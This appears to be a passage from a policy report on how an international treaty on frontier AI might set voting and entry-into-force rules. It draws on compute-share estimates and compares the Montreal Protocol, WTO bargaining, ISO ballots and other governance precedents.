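Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China hosted 15%. Ownership is similarly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

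The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state institute, gives a very different estimate. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites the academy's figures for "intelligent computing", which are 39% for China and 31% for the United States. The academy probably counts many less powerful chips.

| | Location, May 2025 | Ownership, end of 2025 | Chinese institute |
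| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 75% | at least 71% | 31% |
| China | 15% | about 5% | 39% |
| Everyone else | 10% | at most 24% | 30% |
| United States alone | enough | enough | not enough |
| United States and China | enough | enough | enough (70%) |
| Everyone except the United States | not enough | not enough | enough (69%) |
| Everyone except China | enough | enough | not enough (61%) |

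The United States could block the treaty by itself under either of Epoch AI's measures, but China could not. The Chinese figures reverse this, so each government would have a reason to prefer the figures that give it a veto.

Epoch AI's figures are more useful here because they cover the chips that matter for large models. By these figures, the treaty could meet the condition and take effect without China, leaving American companies facing the kind of unrestricted competition that the ozone threshold was supposed to prevent. Requiring eleven ratifications as well wouldn't fix this flaw, since the United States could join with any ten other countries.

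If votes are weighted by location, all countries except China have a combined 85%, so raising the threshold to 90% would make both countries' approval necessary. If votes are weighted by ownership, the threshold would have to be above 95%, which would also let a group of smaller states with 5% between them block the treaty.

It would be simpler to name the states that must join. The IAEA's statute did this flexibly, requiring 18 ratifications that included at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 names 44 states and requires all of them to ratify. Nine still have not, including the United States, Russia and China, so the treaty has never taken effect. The flexible version would not work for AI because there are just two leading states. If a treaty required only one of them, the other could stay out, and requiring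 both would give each a veto.

The choice of voting rule would matter just as much once the treaty was in force. If the treaty used the Montreal Protocol's original rule, members could not tighten a limit without the United States, because the others would have less than half of capacity. A version of the Protocol's 1990 rule could require separate majorities of countries with frontier developers and countries without them. If the first group were just the United States and China, its majority would have to include both, so each would again have a veto.

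### Measuring capacity and assigning it to a country

Engineers can compare different chips by converting them to a common unit. Epoch AI divides the number of simple calculations a chip can do per second by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. The newest Google chip in its example can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

Treaty negotiators would first have to agree on a unit for measuring computing capacity. China has about 11% of capacity by electrical power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data. That is roughly twice its share when capacity is measured in calculations, presumably because its chips do fewer calculations per watt. Measuring by power also makes it less certain that the United States could meet the two-thirds condition alone. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power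 choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024 in the United States, which is almost exactly two-thirds, so a small correction would decide the matter. Officials could spend a long time on a fraction of a percent, as they did with the ballast water treaty.

Some of the chips are also hidden. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. China would have to acknowledge these chips for them to count toward its voting weight.

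Even a visible data centre can be hard to assign to one country. The Emirati company G42 is building a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that it will operate with several American companies. A treaty could count the campus as Emirati because of its location or as partly American because of who runs it. If the treaty went by location, the United Arab Emirates could gain weight from other countries' companies, much as Liberia does from Greek ships. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers abroad can rent time on a machine, so its location doesn't determine who can use it.

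To improve the records, Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number in a registry and having auditors check a random sample. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. These methods would work best on chips whose manufacturers and owners cooperated, so they would do less to reveal smuggled chips.

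Countries' shares can also change quickly. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025, though gaps in the data may explain some of this. On those figures, China alone could have blocked a two-thirds condition in 2022 but not in 2025. The ozone negotiators could use 1986 as a fixed base year, but an AI treaty would need regular recounts, and each one could change who had a veto.

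### Where ozone and ships are poor guides

A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it, so a country's share of CFC consumption was a fair measure of its share of the problem. Computing capacity is a much less accurate measure of risk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than four million of about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs ordinary services, and a state with 5% of world capacity could still host a company that trains a dangerous model.

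CFC manufacturers could also keep their customers by selling a substitute, while a frontier developer that delays a model has no substitute to sell in the meantime. The ozone treaty gained some of the appeal of a coordination standard once the large producers wanted a common timetable, but a limit on AI capabilities would remain an externality standard.

Ships have to enter ports, where officials can inspect them whatever flag they fly, but an AI model can reach customers over the internet without inspection.

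Trade restrictions might transfer better to AI, in the form of the chip controls that Belfield proposes. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. But Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot join most treaties, so the government with direct authority over the most important factories might be unable to vote on the rules or ratify them.

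## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The voting rules in the earlier cases range from a veto for every state to no national vote. The table compares the results of attempts to write a common rule or to set up a body that works on one. It lists the positions of the United States and China even for cases unrelated to AI.

| Case | Decision rule | Time taken | What the text requires | United States and China | Did conduct change? |
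| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OOXML | ISO/IEC ballot | 20 months, with appeals | A file format | US voted yes, China no | Little at first |
| Wi-Fi security | ISO/IEC ballot | 5-month ballot | 802.11i (WAPI failed) | China rejected the result | Little; China kept WAPI |
| Simon and Speck | ISO/IEC ballots | 4 years | Nothing; members cancelled the project | US proposed it | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC ballot | 4 years | A management system for AI | Some US developers certified | Procedures, but no sign of different releases |
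| MPLS-TP maintenance | Assembly of states | 21 months | Either of two designs | Chinese firms backed one | Little; operators already had the equipment |
| 2012 telecoms treaty | Simple majority | 6 years | Efforts against spam and insecurity | China signed, US refused | Little |
| ITU resolution on AI | Consensus in practice | Open to revision every 4 years | Studies and training by the ITU | US helped draft it | No sign among frontier developers |
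| UN cyber norms | Consensus | 11 years | Voluntary restraint | Both accepted | No clear change |
| Cybercrime convention | Two-thirds majority | 5 years, not yet in force | Criminal offences, help with evidence | China signed, US did not | Not yet |
| Autonomous weapons | Strict consensus | 9 years so far | More talks until 2028 | Both accepted | No |
| Mine and cluster munition bans | Willing states, two-thirds vote | Under 2 years each | An end to use, destruction of stocks | Neither joined | Yes, though some members left |
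| EN 18286 | Weighted votes | 38 months | Quality management for high-risk AI | No vote | Too early to tell |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Appointed experts | 10 months | Tests, risk levels, reports | Most leading US developers signed, no major Chinese one | Partly |
| UN panel on AI | Majority vote | 17 months from proposal | Nothing from developers | China supportive, US opposed | No |
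| WAICO | Consensus, then two-thirds | 1 year to signing | Cooperation and training | China only | Not yet operating |
| Wassenaar hacking tools | Consensus of members | Over 8 years to US rules | Export licences | US adopted it late, China outside | Licensing rules did |
| Hiroshima code | Agreement of the G7 | 5 months | Voluntary testing and reporting | US accepted, China outside | Some companies publish reports |
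| Seoul commitments | Each company decides | 9 months to the deadline | Risk limits that companies set themselves | Developers from both | 12 of 20 published a framework |
| REAIM declarations | Each state decides | 3 summits in 3 years | Responsible military use | Both in 2023, neither in 2026 | No sign |
| Montreal Protocol | Votes plus share of consumption | 16 months to take effect | Cuts in CFCs | Both joined | Yes, use fell by 99% |
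| Ballast water | Ratifications plus tonnage | 13 years | Treatment of ballast water | China joined, US did not | Yes |
| Net-zero shipping | Two-thirds, vote postponed | 20 months since first approval | Cleaner fuel or payment | China supportive, US opposed | Not yet |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Both must agree | Weeks | A channel for serious incidents | Both accepted | Too early to tell |

Only the Montreal Protocol combines membership by both countries with a large, measurable change in conduct. Most texts that both accepted required very little, and firmer texts usually lacked the support of at least one of them.

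### The least willing state

In 1980 Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, proposed the "law of the least ambitious program", under which a group goes no further than its least enthusiastic member accepts. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace the law to three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, each state judges a proposal by its expected consequences, and each cares only about its own gains and losses.

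Suppose five states are negotiating how many days a developer must test a frontier model before releasing it. No rule exists yet. Each state would accept any number up to its preferred number, but nothing higher.

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred days of testing | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Frontier models released each year | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under unanimity, state A holds everyone to ten days. A two-thirds rule requires four of the five votes, so the others can outvote A but still need B, and they agree on 20 days. A club of C, D and E can agree on 40 days even if each member has a veto.

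A stricter text doesn't necessarily produce more testing, because a vote can't make A join a treaty. Assume that a state does not follow a rule it has rejected or had no part in, and that developers test only when a rule requires it:

| Arrangement | Days per model | Models covered | Total days of testing a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity among all five | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Two-thirds, with A staying out | 20 | 3 | 60 |
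| Club of C, D and E | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Club of A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The weakest requirement produces the most testing because it is the only one A accepts. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor 2006) argues that overcoming Underdal's law requires limiting participation to the few most important countries. That helps when the reluctant states are unimportant. In this example the most important state is also the most reluctant, so a club of A, B and C achieves no more than all five states did.

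Underdal later added that only "pivotal" states, those the agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took effect even though the United States had rejected it. State A could not stop the others from bringing a treaty into force either, but its refusal would leave seven of the ten models outside the treaty.

The assumption that A refuses anything above ten days is probably too strict. If A dislikes a rule nine days too long as much as one nine days too short, it would prefer 19 days to no rule. A chair who could credibly offer 19 days or nothing would get 19. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, this kind of pressure instead favoured Russia.

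Hovi and Sprinz also show that the order of voting can matter. Suppose A wants 10 days, another state wants 15, and both prefer either number to no rule. If they vote on 15 first, A can safely veto it, knowing that the other state will then accept 10. If they vote on 10 first, the other state can veto it and leave A to choose between 15 days and nothing.

Unanimity can also protect an ambitious rule once it exists. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal. A weak first agreement on AI might therefore be hard to strengthen but also hard to repeal, unless members could leave it, as five countries left the mine treaty.

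Wassenaar's control on hacking tools fits Underdal's law badly. Every member had a veto, but they adopted a rule that went further than many of them realised, and a reluctant government can hold the others back only if it understands what it is agreeing to.

The Dubai telecoms treaty is awkward for the opposite reason. A majority could have passed a firm text but gave up much of its wording in search of a consensus it never reached. Governments often seek consensus even when the formal rules allow a majority vote, so those rules are a poor guide to how they will decide. In figures on environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that members use in practice. Qualified majorities, such as two-thirds, fall from 22% to 8%.

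The option of voting can affect negotiations even if no vote is held. WilmerHale's *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) recommends supporting the search for consensus with "a visible shadow of a vote". Members of the Montreal Protocol negotiated knowing that a vote was possible, and tightened their limits by consensus. But the possibility of a vote puts pressure on a reluctant government only if losing has consequences, as it did under the protocol. A state outvoted on the cybercrime convention could simply stay out of it.

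### When full compliance means little

Governments follow most of the treaties they join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warn against taking much comfort from this. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras with many, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

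Their alternative to counting breaches is to measure the "depth" of an agreement, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Measuring depth changes the ranking in the five-state example. If developers everywhere already test their models for ten days, the unanimous rule has perfect compliance but adds no testing. The two-thirds rule adds ten days for each of three models, and the club of C, D and E adds 30 days for one, so each adds 30 days of testing a year.

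Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut holds if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. A cut of about 37% holds only if retaliation would last forever, and no deeper cut holds at all. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but by the same logic, a commitment to delay releasing an AI model for a long time would need a heavier penalty for breaking it than a promise to write a safety policy would.

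Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American legal scholars, had argued more optimistically that most breaches came from vague wording, governments' limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that openness and practical help worked better than punishment. Their explanation is plausible for a poor country with too few inspectors. It is less convincing for the naval treaty that the main sea powers signed in Washington in 1922, which Downs and colleagues consider unusually ambitious for an arms agreement. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and both navies must have known this.

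The UN's cyber norms fit this argument, since the United States, Russia and China all accepted them and none had to give up much. The European code for general-purpose models also fits, since developers take on more under it and it is tied to a law with large fines. World trade rules fit too. Under the old system, either side in a dispute could block a ruling. When governments took on deeper obligations in the 1990s, they also made rulings automatic unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them.

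Downs and colleagues question even the Montreal Protocol, the clearest success in the table. They note that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and they cite economists who thought the treaty mainly recorded what polluters were already willing to do. This criticism is fair for the original 1987 limits, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. It applies less well to the later limits, which required them to end that use, and to China and India, which held out for financial help before joining.

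The mine ban fits the pattern less well, because its members destroyed millions of mines with almost no enforcement. But few of them needed the mines, so the commitment was shallower than it looks, as the withdrawals by Russia's neighbours suggest.

### Who gains from following the rule

Companies have their own reasons to follow coordination standards but usually need outside pressure to follow externality standards. This difference explains much of the table. Wi-Fi manufacturers adopted 802.11i without any government forcing them to, whereas the shipping framework stalled over targets and payments that would cost ship operators money.

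The two MPLS-TP standards are an exception. Operators and manufacturers would have gained from a common design, but each side had already invested in its own and wanted the other to pay for the change. WAPI was also a coordination standard, and China kept it in use through regulation after other countries had rejected it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception in the other direction. It mostly concerns harm to other people, yet companies pay for certificates because business customers ask for them. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger form of customer pressure. US government purchasing rules made suppliers provide a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a program, which became a de facto security requirement without any treaty. A government that buys enough frontier models could demand test results in the same way, even if buyers are scattered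 across the economy.

Purchasing works best for things a supplier can list. Wasi and colleagues point out that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, governs how a company manages information, while a rule for AI must also cover how the product behaves. A model may respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried during certification. They propose a label covering bias, energy use and the origin of training data, but a buyer couldn't tell from it whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

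Conflicting national laws can also give an externality standard some of the appeal of a coordination standard. Roberts and Ziosi call the effects of one country's rules on companies elsewhere "policy externalities". If Europe, Japan and Brazil each required a different safety report, developers would save money by agreeing on one format. This gives them a reason to want the same rule everywhere, though not a reason to want a strict one.

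### Equal votes and unequal bargaining

Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, have made nearly all important decisions by consensus since 1959. Members are formally equal, and any of them can object. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2003) describes how the United States and the European Community nevertheless bargained hard, dominated the agenda and ended negotiations on terms that favoured them. Steinberg calls this "invisible weighting".

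An abridged version of the study, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), describes how this worked. Washington and Brussels usually drafted a proposal, discussed it with a few other rich countries, and then took it to the "Green Room", an informal meeting of 20 to 35 governments. The text rarely changed much after it reached the full membership. Washington and Brussels had this power mainly because of the size of their markets. They took about 40% of the world's imports in 1994, so a small exporter would have been hurt far more than they would if it lost access to those markets.

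In 1990 American officials devised a plan that some of them called "the power play". The United States and the European Community would put every new agreement into a single package, join a new organisation on those terms, and leave the old GATT. A country that refused the package would lose its guaranteed access to both markets. Many developing countries signed, though they had opposed parts of the package, such as the rules on patents and copyright.

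Steinberg also explains why powerful governments kept equal votes when they could have pushed for weighted ones. Decisions by consensus look more legitimate at home, and the process makes countries reveal what they cannot accept, because a country that stays silent about a draft will find it hard to object later. The leading governments can then put together a package that everyone will tolerate. At the International Monetary Fund, which has weighted votes, the largest members could ignore the others' interests, and some scholars think this is why its board informally adopted consensus.

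American threats during the 2025 shipping talks fit Steinberg's account closely, and the early American drafts on AI at the ITU are a milder example of agenda-setting.

In several other cases, however, powerful states lost. The United States could not get even its allies to approve the NSA's ciphers, and it lost the votes on the Dubai treaty and the UN panel. China lost over WAPI. Most of these defeats did the losing country little harm because they hardly restricted what it did at home. Powerful states seem to apply the most pressure when losing would harm their interests, as a strict rule on frontier AI would.

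Weaker countries have also used their formal right to say no. At a Montreal trade meeting in December 1988, five Latin American governments withheld their consent after the United States and the European Community failed to agree on agriculture. SUNS (1988), a trade bulletin, reported that this was the first time in GATT's 41 years that developing countries had mattered. Their refusal held up the talks but did not prevent the power play two years later. WilmerHale notes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto.

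Steinberg expected invisible weighting to become harder as power spread to more countries. That was a good prediction. The next round of trade talks began in 2001, and members never completed it.

Trade differs from frontier AI because the strongest economies wanted stricter rules on patents and services, and used their power to make other countries accept them. A universal rule on frontier AI would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China, and those two countries could use the same bargaining power to weaken or avoid it.

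### What equal votes do achieve

Equal voting has worked well when no powerful state had to give something up. SC 42's members have agreed on definitions that companies and regulators in many countries can share. The experts on autonomous weapons produced a text defining these weapons even though their governments disagreed about banning them. Legislators need definitions to write restrictions, although the definitions do not restrict anyone by themselves.

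Equal votes have also let members refuse technology they did not trust, such as the NSA's ciphers, which might have passed under weighted votes. But the right to refuse is only useful to members who can assess what they are voting on, as ISO's approval of Dual_EC showed.

Breadth is another strength, particularly at the UN. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on capacity-building. The United States led the first and China the second, and both passed without a vote. Neither is binding, but they show that each country could support the other's text, and they gave smaller governments wording to use in their own policies.

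### From a small group to everyone

A small group could write a rule first and a universal body could adopt it later, which might combine the speed of a club with the reach of the UN. Analysts have made similar arguments about climate change. Falkner (2015) describes a growing number who want small groups to replace UN climate talks or at least add to them, and quotes Victor on the practical benefits of building agreements around the core interests of a few countries.

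This sequence has worked several times:

- Twenty governments agreed on the cyber norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them the same year.
- The OECD adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and a month later the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.
- The IEEE wrote 802.11i, and ISO and IEC members approved it less than two years later.
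- The Budapest Convention gave the drafters of the UN cybercrime convention a text to borrow from.

Trade law is the best example of a case with demanding obligations. When the Tokyo Round of trade talks ended in 1979, governments could choose whether to accept separate codes on subjects such as subsidies. By 1990, only 13 of more than 75 developing countries in GATT had accepted the subsidies code, according to Simmons and Steinberg. The World Trade Organization made the code's successor binding on every member from 1995.

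That took about 16 years and a credible threat to leave. The result was also less universal in practice than on paper, because most developing countries seemed unable to implement the new intellectual property rules, and some of their negotiators came to think the whole package had left them worse off. The norms and principles on AI spread much faster, but governments had to give up very little to accept them.

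A universal body can also reject or heavily change what a small group sends it, as ISO's members did with OOXML. Other rules made by small groups, such as the Hiroshima code, have not reached a universal body. REAIM's declarations lost support from one summit to the next.

The successful groups generally included the main producers or had something that outsiders wanted. The United States, Russia and China all helped write the cyber norms. The founders of the World Trade Organization controlled access to the largest markets. A group of countries without frontier AI developers would have only its markets to offer.

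For frontier AI, the second stage would mainly add countries that do not build the most capable models. Adding them would bring the benefits that supporters of universal participation describe, but it would do little about the United States or China if either had refused to join the first group.

### How far the comparison goes

The table's 23 rows are not independent tests, because the change of US president in January 2025 probably affected at least five of them: autonomous weapons, REAIM, the UN panel, net-zero shipping and the ITU's resolution on AI. With a different election result, consensus might have looked more successful under the same voting rules.

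Most of the cases also attracted attention because governments or companies fought over them. ISO and IEC publish many standards with little public argument, so OOXML, WAPI and the NSA's ciphers make their process look more contentious than it usually is. The table is therefore better evidence of what happens when an important member objects than of these organisations' ordinary work. Such an objection is likely with a strict rule on frontier AI.

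Governments also choose the voting rule, as well as how much a treaty requires of them. They care so much about the outcome of weapons talks that they insist on a veto and would find it difficult to agree under any rule. Comparisons within one subject are therefore more informative. The landmine talks are the best example, because the states working by consensus and those that agreed on a ban a year later were dealing with the same weapon. The choice of forum and the voting rule probably explain much of the difference between the two texts, although the membership also changed.

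Finally, most of the technologies changed slowly. CFCs stayed the same throughout the ozone talks, and landmines worked much the same way in 1997 as in 1980. A rule on frontier AI that names particular capabilities or tests would go out of date much faster, and only the European code, which is 17 months old, offers much experience of keeping such a rule current.
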